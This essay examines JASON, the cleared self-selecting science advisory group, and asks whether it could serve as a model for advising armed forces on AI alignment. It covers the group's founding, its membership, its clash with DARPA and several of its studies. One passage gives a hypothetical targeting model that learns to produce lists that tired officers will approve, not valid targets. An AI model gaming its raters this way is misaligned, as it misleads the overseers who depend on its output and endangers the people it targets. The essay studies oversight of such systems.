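# JASON and cleared independent science advisers as a model for advising militaries on AI alignment

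## What JASON is and why it is proposed as a model for AI advice

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, most of them university professors, who advise the US government on technical problems that are often secret. They have done so since 1960, mainly for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The members, who call themselves Jasons, spend six weeks of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from government agencies. Jasons pick their own new members, whereas the Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers.

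The science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, counted 30 to 40 JASON members, half of them physicists, and between five and ten client agencies. By 2019 the membership had grown to around 60, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The group answers technical questions and stays out of policy. For example, it will work out whether a satellite could detect the heat of an enemy missile launch, but leave others to decide whether the country should build it.

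Armed forces have begun to depend on AI systems whose behavior even the developers cannot fully predict, and they need advice on how far to trust those systems. JASON's members have done a similar job for nuclear weapons, sensors and missile defense for more than sixty years. The group is therefore an obvious model, but whether it is a good one depends on how it works and on the results of its advice.

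### Founding, 1958 to 1960

JASON grew out of the alarm over Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In 1958 three Princeton professors, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, brought together 23 scientists for a study named Project 137. Marvin Stern, a mathematician from the missile industry who took part, explained its purpose to the historian Finn Aaserud in *Interview of Marvin Stern* (1987), saying that the Russians had insulted the United States and the government wanted something spectacular in reply. One proposal that continued after the study ended was Project Bassoon, a plan to signal submerged submarines with very long radio waves.

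Stern had sat on several defense committees, and it bothered him that he kept meeting the same people, whatever the subject. He thought the government should find bright young academics who knew nothing about defense, show them its problems, and let them decide which ones were worth studying. He admitted to Aaserud that he also hoped to get them hooked on defense work. He proposed the idea in a letter to the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that supplied civilian analysts to the Pentagon.

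According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), three physicists from Project 137, Keith Brueckner, Marvin "Murph" Goldberger and Kenneth Watson, planned to start a firm called Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Academic physicists were earning good money from summer consulting, but the defense contractors who hired them were making twice as much, and the three wanted to bypass the contractors. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist who had just become a vice-president of IDA, flew with Stern to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and persuaded them to set up inside IDA instead. Herbert York, who oversaw research at the Pentagon, approved $250,000.

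Palladium dates the founding to December 1959, after the Los Alamos meeting and another in Washington. Finkbeiner dates the first gathering, of about 20 physicists, to January 1960. The first summer study followed that year. The Pentagon's research agency had named the venture Project Sunrise. The members disliked that name, and Mildred Goldberger, Murph's wife, suggested Jason, after the hero who sought the Golden Fleece. The name is written in capital letters but is not an acronym.

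Wheeler had wanted something bigger, a full-time defense laboratory. The plan failed, apparently because nobody would run it; Wheeler and Goldberger both turned the job down. Panofsky (2006), in *The Jasons*, a review of Finkbeiner's book-length history, notes how little enthusiasm the laboratory aroused. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist and a JASON member since 1965, also stresses that JASON, by contrast, fitted around a professor's ordinary duties. David Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of David Katcher*, that people like Townes and Goldberger would never have entered the civil service but would come to a place with the atmosphere of a university. The founders got first-rate people by asking for part of the summer and letting them keep their jobs, and for anyone hoping to build a similar body, this arrangement probably matters more than the famous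 names.

Even so, the model may not work elsewhere. Britain tried for years to create its own JASON, with help from JASON's leaders, and failed because British physicists did not want to join. Palladium blames a European disdain for applied science. That explanation is a little too simple, but the failure shows that the right organizational structure doesn't guarantee that the right people will join.

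### Clearances, sponsors and contracts

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. Jasons hold top-secret clearances, and when Finkbeiner wrote, between half and three-quarters of their studies were classified. A clearance alone does not give access to the most sensitive programs, each of which has its own list of people who may know about it.

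Stern recalled that Goldberger, then JASON's chairman, once came running into his government office, furious that Stern was paying for a worthless scientific experiment on a satellite. Goldberger was right about the science, but the experiment was a cover for a highly classified program to which he had no access. Stern told the story to praise a sharp outsider who could tell good work from bad, but it also shows that such advisers can reach the wrong conclusion because they lack one fact.

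The *sponsor* is the agency that orders and pays for a study, and the *tasking* is the written question it gives JASON. JASON needs an established organization to hold its contract and handle its travel, security and accounts. IDA did this until 1972, the Stanford Research Institute from 1973 to 1982, and the MITRE Corporation from 1983, according to SNAC's archival record, *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. IDA and MITRE both run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are nonprofit research organizations that work for the government under long contracts. FFRDCs have permanent professional staff, whereas the Jasons return to their universities at the end of the summer.

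Agencies have ordered JASON studies through an *umbrella contract*, formally an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. The government sets the terms once, and agencies can then order separate studies without a new competition each time. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it also makes the whole group depend on one agreement. When the Defense Department moved to end the umbrella contract in 2019, it offered to buy a single study instead. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted an official who said that a single-study contract would lack the structure other agencies used to commission their own work.

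### AI alignment, and what armed forces already use

AI alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The question hardly comes up with most military equipment, because engineers specify what a radar, for example, should do and build parts that do it. Developers instead train a large AI model on enormous amounts of text, then adjust it toward outputs that score well. They have to infer the model's aims from its behavior because they cannot read them from the design.

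In a hypothetical case, a headquarters uses a model to draft target lists, and the developer trains it further on officers' ratings of those lists. The training might produce a model that finds valid targets, or one that has learned to write lists a tired officer will approve. Both would earn good ratings, but the second would be misaligned, and the two would behave differently only where the officers could not check the lists.

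Unreliability is a different fault from misalignment. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but even a model that got every fact right could still be misaligned.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at any time, including those a company has not released. The US military has already used such models in war. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military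 uses to analyze intelligence and plan operations.

Claude's share of that work is less clear than the sentence suggests. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a similar figure but credits Maven as a whole. Defense One (2026) cautioned in March that Claude was one part of a larger system. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, said the command had probably used Claude inside Maven, but noted that the details were not public. DefenseScoop reported that Central Command's chief confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" and said humans would always make the final decision to shoot, but that he named no product. It seems safe to say that a frontier model helped plan the campaign, and that outsiders do not know how much it helped.

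Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only hours before Central Command used the company's model, Claude, in its strike on Tehran, The Soufan Center noted. The designation followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on the model's use. The department had six months to phase Claude out, and in March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use it (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). The Pentagon's reliance on frontier AI grew anyway. On May 1 the department went from one authorized frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight. By September all the US combatant commands were using Maven, and the Pentagon's AI chief said it was spreading into logistics, supply chains and budget data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

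### Who can tell a commander the truth about a model?

The Pentagon has left itself little time to evaluate the AI models it buys. Under a January 2026 strategy, it must adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive any testing requirement that is not in statute. In a national security memorandum of June 5, the White House made "assurance" one of four pillars, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Being steerable and controllable comes close to alignment. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the White House named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

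The company that trained a model knows the most about it and wants to sell it. The office fielding the model is working to a 30-day deadline. Bad news can get lost even if everyone in both places is honest. Finkbeiner reports a hypothetical example from JASON's sponsors, in which an agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board hesitates to kill it and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is just being polite and asks JASON instead, a step one sponsor compared to throwing raw meat to a lion.

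She also gives a real example, an army program to develop a rail gun, which uses electric current to drive a projectile along metal rails. JASON found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery, but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs. The Pentagon's research office ended the program.

A military that buys frontier AI could use that kind of answer from people who neither sell the systems nor command the program. Outside advice is not the only remedy. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to build up its own policy, workforce and infrastructure, and they have a point, because a panel that meets for six weeks a year cannot examine each new model within a month of its release. Such a panel might instead judge whether the department's own tests can detect misalignment at all, and say so plainly if they can't.

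### Three tests

The tests of JASON's record, and of any body modeled on it, are whether the advisers are independent, whether they are competent on the question they are asked, and whether anyone acts on their advice.

Independent advisers can give an unwelcome answer without losing their seats or their income. Their independence depends largely on administrative arrangements, such as who picks the members, who writes the tasking, who pays, and who can suppress the report. Finkbeiner says a government should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." AI adds a conflict of interest that is absent from her account of the rail gun, because a scientist who is independent of the Pentagon may still own shares in the company whose model is under review.

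Advisers need to be competent on the question at hand, and a Nobel Prize is weak evidence of that. The first Jasons were nuclear and particle physicists whom the government wanted to consult about nuclear weapons, so their expertise closely matched the questions. As the questions changed, JASON began adding biologists in the 1990s and ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. The Jasons do not think they can usefully do social science, so they tell sponsors this and turn such work away. Alignment research involves a good deal of mathematics and experiment, which should suit them, but it also takes practical knowledge of how companies train large models, which a distinguished physicist may not have.

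The hardest thing to establish about JASON is whether anyone acts on its advice. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies, most of its reports disappear into classified programs or the bureaucracy, and sponsors prefer to discuss its influence in general terms. Much of the published praise comes from members and satisfied customers. Panofsky, for example, had been a Jason for four decades when he called the independence of such insiders "a unique asset." The rail gun is stronger evidence of influence, because an identifiable office ended a specific program on JASON's advice. Officials can also use advice for another purpose, as the Air Force did with the sensors that Jasons proposed during the Vietnam War in the hope of reducing the violence.

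A body can do well on one of these tests at the expense of another. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, so a panel with strict conflict-of-interest rules may struggle to find members who understand the systems. A sponsor also has a reason to stop consulting a panel that is free to embarrass it.

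## How JASON chooses its members and carries out a study

The Jasons spend only about six weeks together each summer, but a study takes most of a year from the first talks with a sponsor to the final report. The chair starts by matching people to problems. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who took over as chair in 2011, planned to sum up each member's expertise in a few keywords and ask the regular sponsors which expertise they needed most, according to Finkbeiner. Jasons have no patience for what they call "standing around admiring the problem." The questions have to be specific and answerable, and the answers have to be of some use to the sponsoring agency.

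### From the spring meeting to the report

Jasons and sponsors settle the summer's agenda at a regular three-day spring meeting in Washington, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). The contractor that manages JASON, currently MITRE, writes the formal proposals for each topic. It also hosts at least four meetings a year and supplies classified offices and computers, according to a May 2026 Pentagon notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) adds that the contractor must run an accredited secure facility and manage clearances for the most restricted programs. A professor with a teaching job could not do any of this alone, so a new advisory body would need someone to do it from the first day.

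The main session runs from about mid-June to early August in La Jolla, a seaside district of San Diego. The members describe their offices there as grubby. SNAC places the offices at General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor. The location is surprising because JASON prides itself on its distance from industry.

The physicist Lewis Branscomb, a member in the 1960s, described those summers to Aaserud in *Lewis Branscomb* (1986), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics. The leaders laid out the work areas before the members arrived, and each member volunteered for a problem. Officers and weapons scientists came to brief them. Nearly all the members attended the important briefings, whichever problem they had chosen, and they could all see one another's material. The Air Force might come one week and the Navy the next, so the Jasons ended up telling each service what the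 other was doing.

Members presented their progress in seminars. Nobody formally reviewed an individual's performance, but Branscomb recalled that it was too embarrassing to have nothing to show, because the others would conclude you weren't as smart as they were.

He also gave the example of a study of how to defend hardened sites, in which someone needed to know how well concrete conducts heat. Branscomb got up to fetch a handbook, but before he could leave the room, a theorist had begun to calculate the figure from basic physics, and came within 30 percent of the right answer. The handbook would have been about as quick and more accurate, but the theorist could adapt the calculation if a sponsor later proposed a different material. Branscomb thought an error of 30 percent hardly mattered, because the serious mistakes in military analysis were usually off by a factor of a thousand.

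Jasons still work in roughly this way. Finkbeiner says that their answers rest on equations and arguments from first principles, and that they occasionally do experiments, though they would not give her an example. Other members criticize the drafts. The finished report is due to the sponsor by October 1, and the sponsor has a large say in who else may read it. In 2002 the chair, Steven Koonin, counted about 15 studies under way, half of them classified (Physics Today, *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*, 2002). Other reporting from that spring put the number at 20 to 30 a year, most of them secret.

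This process depends on members turning up. Jasons call the problem of attendance the "sticking coefficient," a term from surface physics for the share of atoms that stay where they land. Some members come for four days a week, skip a summer, or appear only for the studies that interest them. "It can't be done casually," one of the others told Finkbeiner. They dislike partial attendance because much of the value comes from long arguments among people who have heard the same briefings.

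### Who gets in

Only JASON members choose new members, and in practice a steering committee decides, so ordinary members have less say than "self-selecting" suggests. Branscomb, who never sat on the committee, did not know who had picked him. He assumed that JASON's leaders had consulted IDA, which then held JASON's contract.

Reportedly, two to five people join each year. At that rate, a group of 60 or 70 would take 12 to 35 years to replace itself. Joyce had been a member for 14 years when he became chair, less than the median. He told Finkbeiner that it takes about that long to learn "who's on the chess board and how things are done." Members can stay as long as they like unless the leadership asks them to leave, but at 65 they become senior advisers, who are less active. Because members serve so long, they can tell sponsors about earlier programs that the sponsors' own staff, who change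 jobs every few years, may not know about. Long service also makes the group slow to bring in people from new fields of science.

According to *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), the formal requirements for a candidate are significant research accomplishments, tenure at a research university and a willingness to give up the summer. A candidate must also be able to get a security clearance. The government cannot appoint members, but it can in effect block a candidate by denying a clearance.

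JASON has not always insisted on tenure, and its leadership can evidently make exceptions for people it wants. Richard Garwin, one of its best-known members, made his career at IBM. Claire Max, the first woman to join, worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory before she moved to a university. By 2019 some Jasons worked in private industry, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*.

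In the early 1970s JASON's main sponsor moved into materials and computer science, and the group began to admit people from outside physics, "after some acrimony," according to Finkbeiner. By 2002 it had about 50 members, according to Physics Today, and Jasons told Puzzanghera that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in fields other than physics. About half were still physicists in 2019. According to the Pentagon's 2026 notice, JASON now has approximately 70 members. Counts from different years are inconsistent (Finkbeiner's figure for 2011 is lower than the one for 2002), probably because only some include the senior advisers.

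JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004 and reportedly $1,200 a day in 2019. At the later rate, a member would earn $36,000 for six five-day weeks. That is a good supplement to a professor's salary, but Finkbeiner reports that Jasons could make ten times as much consulting for industry. In the 1960s, Branscomb received $400 toward renting a house in La Jolla for seven weeks, which was enough for a very pleasant one. He regarded the money as a bribe to the families, who got a vacation by the sea while the physicists worked.

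### Where the independence comes from

JASON's independence comes from several separate arrangements, each of which guards against a different kind of pressure.

JASON members have careers elsewhere, so an official who dislikes a report cannot block its author's promotion or fire the author, as a superior could with a government scientist. Because the fee is low, a professor who isn't invited back loses only a few weeks' income and has little financial reason to soften a finding. For a scientist who lived on consulting, the same contract might be half a year's earnings.

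Most Jasons also have no product to sell, which makes them less likely to give advice that favors their own company. Such advice is a worry at the Pentagon, whose other scientific advisers often come from the defense industry. Jasons can still have conflicts of interest, though. A professor may hold a research grant from the agency under review or advise a start-up, and members from private industry have employers with their own interests.

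No official can replace JASON's members. An official with that power could influence future reports without editing them, by replacing a couple of members whose conclusions the official disliked each year until the reports were more favorable.

JASON works for several sponsors so that it still has work if it displeases one of them. In 2011, about 60 percent of its questions came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, and the rest came from other sponsors that changed over time. It had more requests than it could accept.

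The first three arrangements protect the individual member much better than they protect the group. JASON cannot operate without a contract, even though its professors can do without JASON. Joyce described it to Finkbeiner as "a collective independent contractor" that depends on billable hours. A sponsor that controlled the contract could therefore threaten the whole group at once, as one did in 2002.

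### The break with DARPA

For four decades JASON's main contract came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. Tony Tether became DARPA's director in June 2001. In *Dr. Tony Tether*, an interview for the agency's history, he recalled finding separate fiefdoms and taking back control of the money from the office heads, some of whom left.

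Late that year DARPA told JASON to admit three new members. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet company and the other from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. The Jasons discussed the three, decided they fell short of JASON's standards, and refused. DARPA pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and that the rest also passed through its contract. JASON could admit the three or lose both DARPA's money and the contract through which it received the rest. It still refused, and early in 2002 DARPA canceled the contract.

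The contract was worth $1.5 million a year. According to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, the Department of Energy and other agencies provided another $2.25 million, and those agencies had no dispute with JASON. But their money reached JASON through DARPA, so having several sponsors protected the group much less than it appeared to.

The refusal won JASON a good deal of support. On March 26 Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the leaders of the House committees that oversee defense and its budget. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reprints his letter, in which he argued that members who owed their seats to the Pentagon would feel obliged to it and that JASON's advice would suffer. Koonin said the group would hold its spring meeting with or without a contract.

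None of the three candidates got into JASON. The office of the Secretary of Defense asked the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which sits above DARPA, whether JASON was worth keeping. The research and engineering office decided that it was, and on May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract to run until the end of the year, with MITRE still handling administration. The sum presumably included money from other agencies, since Koonin had expected the new sponsor itself to pay slightly less than DARPA had.

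Tether declined to discuss the dispute. His spokeswoman, Jan Walker, would not comment on the three candidates, but she gave Puzzanghera a reason for the cancellation. She said that JASON had been very valuable in the Cold War, when the problems were things like detecting submarines, but that technology had since moved toward computing and the Jasons had chosen to stay with physics.

Jasons called this nonsense. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, listed computer science, biology and chemical engineering among the members' fields, and the group had produced ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. This answers the charge that JASON was a club of aging physicists. It is a weaker answer to Walker's complaint, because ten reports on biology are little evidence that a group understands information technology. JASON did have computer scientists, but none of its defenders said how many.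 DARPA may have been right about the gap, even if its remedy was bad. JASON had broadened once before, in the 1970s, because a sponsor's needs changed, and the group was better as a result.

Others suspected politics, since some of JASON's findings were at odds with the Bush administration's positions on missile defense and on whether the country might need to resume nuclear testing. Several members told Physics Today that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda, and congressional staff said that many people on Capitol Hill saw a political motive. No document has surfaced to prove it. Later events also weaken the theory, since the office of Bush's own defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, prompted the rescue, and the president's science adviser, John Marburger, praised the group in public. It seems enough of an explanation that a new director was tightening his control over the agency's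 money and wanted more people from the computer industry.

Outsiders cannot settle whether the three deserved a place, because JASON never released their names. The tenure rule would have excluded the two executives, but the group had admitted a man from IBM. Whatever the three candidates' merits, the Jasons were surely right to refuse them, because if they had accepted members under threat of losing their contract, the next director could have demanded more.

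The selection rule survived because the Jasons were willing to let the group end rather than give the rule up, which was easier for people with other jobs, and because a more senior official decided to keep the group. No law or contract term required that decision. DARPA, which runs some of the Pentagon's most speculative projects, lost its bluntest reviewers, and it and JASON had still not reconciled nine years later, when Finkbeiner wrote.

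### The case against a closed circle

Branscomb called JASON probably the most elitist institution he had ever dealt with. It had no open process for finding or appointing members, and by 1986 he considered this un-American and doubted it could still work. But he also thought the elitism was part of why JASON had been good, because clever people competed hard to impress one another.

A group that recruits this way tends to find people it already knows. The physicist Richard Blankenbecler, for instance, came into JASON through his university work with Goldberger, its first chairman, according to the summary of his interview for AIP (1987). Goldberger may well have picked the best person available, but an equally talented scientist who had never worked near a Jason would have had a much smaller chance of joining, and would probably never have known there was anything to apply for.

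The clearest evidence of a drawback in how JASON chooses members is how few women it has admitted. It had none until Claire Max joined in 1983, more than twenty years after its founding. In a roundtable summarized by AIP, two longtime members, Kenneth Watson and Roy Schwitters, said other women were slow to follow and linked this to the "boys club" atmosphere of professional life at the time. Physics departments had few women to recruit, but women made up about 10 percent of JASON in 2002 and, by Finkbeiner's count, 10 percent in 2011, when the group had long been recruiting biologists too. A woman, the physicist Ellen Williams, became chair in 2019.

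The same habit can leave out a whole field. Physicists know who the good physicists are, and once a few biologists had joined, they could recommend others, but somebody has to bring in the first few people from a new field. If a group like JASON took up AI alignment, its members might not know which researchers in that young field were good, and those researchers might not know the group existed.

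The secrecy makes all of this hard to check. JASON publishes no full list of members, and professors who belong to it rarely mention it on their résumés. In 2019 Russell Hemley, then the chair, was one of the few members who identified themselves publicly. A sponsor can presumably learn who worked on its study, but journalists and outside scientists usually can't, so they can't tell whether an author had a financial stake in the answer or whether the panel lacked a specialist it obviously needed.

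The defenders' best reply, and a strong argument for letting members choose new members, is that nobody in government can pack the panel. When DARPA wanted different members, it had to demand them openly, and when that failed, it had to cancel a contract, which brought in Congress and the newspapers. With an appointed board, an official can let some terms expire and choose new people, and may never have to explain why. This argument does not justify keeping members' names secret, since a group could elect its own members and still publish their names and what they own.

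## Who sets JASON's questions and who controls its reports

Government officials cannot choose JASON's members, but they choose its questions and decide who may read its reports. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), each study has its own task order, in effect a small contract under the umbrella contract, and the Jasons do all their work under these orders. If a Jason notices a more important problem related to the assigned one, there is no funding to study it.

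The Jasons have some freedom to choose their own questions and to challenge a sponsor's request. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an index of the public studies, includes a 2020 report on reopening university laboratories during the pandemic, a question JASON set itself. It also includes a 2004 study of whales that had beached themselves near sonar exercises. The sponsor wanted a safer sonar signal, but the Jasons replied that this was not yet possible because nobody knew how the sonar was hurting the whales.

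A narrow question is harder for the Jasons to resist than an impossible one, because they can answer it correctly and still leave out what matters. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, gives an example from stockpile stewardship, the program to keep nuclear weapons reliable without explosive tests. The Department of Energy asked JASON to evaluate the program's science, but not to say which projects were essential or worth their cost. A favorable report on the science could then help defend every project in the program. Mello was a critic of the program and also doubted JASON's independence, because its study chairman, Sidney Drell, had close ties to the department, but his complaint about the narrow question holds up even if one supports the program.

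The sponsor also decides what the Jasons see. Goldberger's mistake about the cover-story satellite shows how a missing briefing can spoil a sound analysis, and the Jasons may never find out that they missed one.

### Havana syndrome, from tasking to use

In late 2016 American diplomats in Cuba began to report strange noises, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. The illness became known as Havana syndrome, and many people suspected a microwave weapon. In 2018 the State Department asked JASON what could have produced the noises and other sensations, and how to protect staff in their homes. JASON considered only the cases in Cuba, although reports had begun to come in from other countries.

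JASON's *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018) draws on eight recordings, the published medical data, some briefings, and an interview with one embassy employee. It concentrates on two phone videos the employee had made. The Jasons compared the pitch and pulse rate of the noise with recordings of insects and worn machinery. The Indies short-tailed cricket was the best match once they allowed for echoes in the room. The noise seemed to stop when the employee closed the back door, and the Wi-Fi kept working throughout, which counted against powerful radio pulses. The Jasons judged it "highly unlikely" that microwaves had produced the same noise both in people's heads and in their phones.

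This explained the noise much better than the illness. JASON knew of only one case in which somebody had recorded the noise as the symptoms began. Doctors had found some objective signs of neurological damage, and JASON accepted that these made a harmful exposure more likely. But nobody had tested the diplomats before they went to Cuba, so the damage might have been older. JASON thought psychological effects might explain important parts of the illness, but insisted that the suffering was real. It also could not rule out that an adversary had played harmless sounds to hide some other cause.

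The State Department received the report, which was marked secret, in November 2018. It also commissioned a panel of the National Academies of Sciences, which concluded in 2020 that microwaves were the most plausible cause. The panel had never received JASON's report. BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy in 2021 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and asked the department why the panel had not been given the report, but a spokesperson declined to say.

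Specialists could argue about the analysis only after that release. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favors the microwave theory, objected that an ordinary recorder cannot pick up the sound that microwaves create inside the head, so he believed the recordings could not have come from real cases. This is a good objection to the view that crickets explain everything, but it weakens JASON's own claim, that microwaves could not account for the recordings, less. Another biomedical engineer, Kenneth Foster, thought the report had ruled out the microwave theory. The National Academies panel needed to hear this debate in 2020, before it reached its conclusion.

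The public and Congress did not have the report either. Days before BuzzFeed News published it, the House of Representatives voted 427–0 to compensate affected officials, while news reports widely blamed Russia. The vote may well have been right, since sick people need help whatever made them sick, but the public debate around it did not include JASON's contrary evidence.

BuzzFeed News received two conflicting official answers about whether the advice had any effect inside the government. The State Department spokesperson said that the report had "assisted us in our ongoing investigation." A senior official in the Biden administration said that it "has not informed our response," and that a new panel would have the full range of the government's information. This implies that earlier studies, perhaps including JASON's, had lacked some of it.

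A second JASON report, dated October 2021, again found no compelling evidence of a deliberate attack. The intelligence agencies later came to a similar view, but no public intelligence assessment relies on JASON's analysis, and no public record shows analysts changing their minds after reading it. Another possible influence is a 2019 FBI report, which argued that the illness was probably a "social contagion." *F.B.I. Releases Redacted Report on Havana Syndrome* (Goldman and Barnes, 2024) cites current and former officials who said the FBI's analysis had sown doubt in the CIA and parts of the first Trump administration.

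House Intelligence Committee members called the agencies' view "dubious at best" in *Crawford, CIA Subcommittee Release Interim Report on Havana Syndrome* (2024), and said a foreign adversary was increasingly likely to be behind some cases. They also accused the agencies of obstructing their investigation.

### The crop report, and why sponsors want to own the answer

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) also withheld a JASON report, but it could not cite secrets in the report as the State Department could. *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production* was an unclassified study that JASON wrote for USDA in 2016. Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, requested a copy in August 2018. Seven months later, USDA (2019) refused to release any of the study's 133 pages.

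The department relied on a FOIA exemption that protects an agency's internal deliberations. To qualify, a document must come before a policy decision and contain opinions or recommendations about it. The Jasons are outside consultants, but the department argued that their report counted as internal because it had asked for their advice. It said that releasing the report would discourage frank discussion among its staff and might confuse the public about its policies. More than two years after the study, the department did not name any policy that it was still considering.

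Aftergood appealed. The federation's index now lists the report among the unclassified studies it offers, so a copy has probably come out since.

The same department had handled a related subject openly. In 2014 its statistics agency asked the National Academies to assess its county-level crop estimates, which officials use in distributing farm subsidies and providing crop insurance. The Academies published the study, with its statement of task, in 2017. Farmers and insurers could read the experts' reasoning and report any mistakes they thought they had found.

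The public record does not show whether JASON's crop report changed anything. A memo accepting or rejecting its recommendations would help settle the question, as would a change in the department's methods that matched a proposal only JASON had made. But people who could not read the report did not know which changes to look for.

Sponsors have understandable reasons for wanting to control JASON's reports. The Jasons may find that a program the sponsoring official has defended for years doesn't work. An official who reads this first has time to fix the program or end it without a public fight. Officials would presumably ask fewer questions that could threaten their own programs if every report went straight to newspapers or a rival agency.

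Because the sponsor owns the report, it can also classify an unclassified one after someone asks to see it. In 2018, JASON wrote an unclassified study of satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The government classified the study after receiving a FOIA request for it. Officials may have found something sensitive on a second reading, or they may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which.

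A sponsor can avoid this by settling the matter when it commissions the study. When the National Science Foundation asked JASON in 2019 whether other countries were exploiting the openness of American research, it requested an unclassified report that universities could read and discuss.

### The laser guide star

Air turbulence blurs a telescope's view of the sky. Astronomers can correct for this by measuring how the air has distorted the light of a bright star, then bending a flexible mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel the distortion. Few stars are bright enough for this, so astronomers can instead use a *laser guide star*, an artificial star made by lighting up a patch of the atmosphere with a laser, in nearly the same direction as the object they want to see.

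Several people seem to have thought of this independently in the early 1980s, according to *Sodium-layer Synthetic*, an article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Julius Feinleib, who worked for an optics company, suggested using laser light scattered back by the air. William Happer, a Jason who later chaired the group, proposed aiming the laser at a layer of sodium atoms much higher up.

The military wanted sharp pictures of satellites and missiles, so the work was secret. *Revolutionary Imaging* (Duffner, 2008), a history by an Air Force historian, dates the Air Force's sponsorship to the summer of 1982. In 1983 a team led by Robert Fugate in New Mexico pointed a laser close to Polaris, the North Star, and measured the distortion in the returning laser light and in the starlight. The two closely matched, so the laser light could serve as an artificial star in place of a real one.

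The idea appeared in the open scientific literature in 1985, but astronomers did not learn that anyone had shown it could work until May 1991, when Fugate presented the results to nearly 400 of them in Seattle. He showed a picture of a double star more than 25 times sharper than the uncorrected view. According to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), astronomers were delighted, but also shocked to learn how long the Air Force had been working on it.

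The secrecy was reasonable at first, since the Soviet Union would have wanted better pictures of American satellites. It became harder to defend after 1985, although the Air Force's results would still have shown a rival which methods worked. The secrecy hurt civilian astronomers, who had no say in the decision and did not know anyone was making it.

JASON probably played a real but limited part in the invention. Fugate's first test used scattering from the air, the version Feinleib had suggested, so the Air Force might well have built a guide star without JASON. The sodium idea is easier to credit to a Jason, because the Lincoln Laboratory article attributes it to Happer.

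The physicist Freeman Dyson, a longtime Jason, told the interview archive Web of Stories that Claire Max had pushed for declassification and had useful connections at Livermore. Duffner instead says that William Thompson, a technical adviser at an Air Force laboratory, led the effort, though they could both be right. The Cold War was also ending, which would have made the decision easier. The dated requests for declassification, and the reasons officials gave for granting them, would show whether Max's pressure mattered or whether the Air Force was about to release the work anyway.

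### Brilliant Pebbles

The sponsor of the Brilliant Pebbles study wanted a favorable answer before the study began. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, had proposed Brilliant Pebbles to defend the United States with thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would spot a rising Soviet missile with its own sensors and ram it, without waiting for orders from a vulnerable central satellite. Wood thought that about 7,000 would be enough and that mass production could cut the price to $100,000 each.

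The program belonged to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's effort to build a missile shield. The initiative's chief scientist, O'Dean Judd, helped set up a JASON review in 1989. According to *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), Judd was already certain the concept was sound and saw JASON's agreement as important validation. Others in the program opposed the review because they expected the Jasons to be biased against it.

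John Cornwall, who led the study, briefed the program's director, General George Monahan, that August. Cornwall said the Jasons had found no technological "show-stoppers." The written report, dated October, was more guarded. JASON saw no *obvious* show-stopper and thought research on such interceptors deserved continued support. But it warned that readily available parts might not perform well enough, that commercial electronics were not hardened against nuclear explosions, and that the Soviets might find effective countermeasures.

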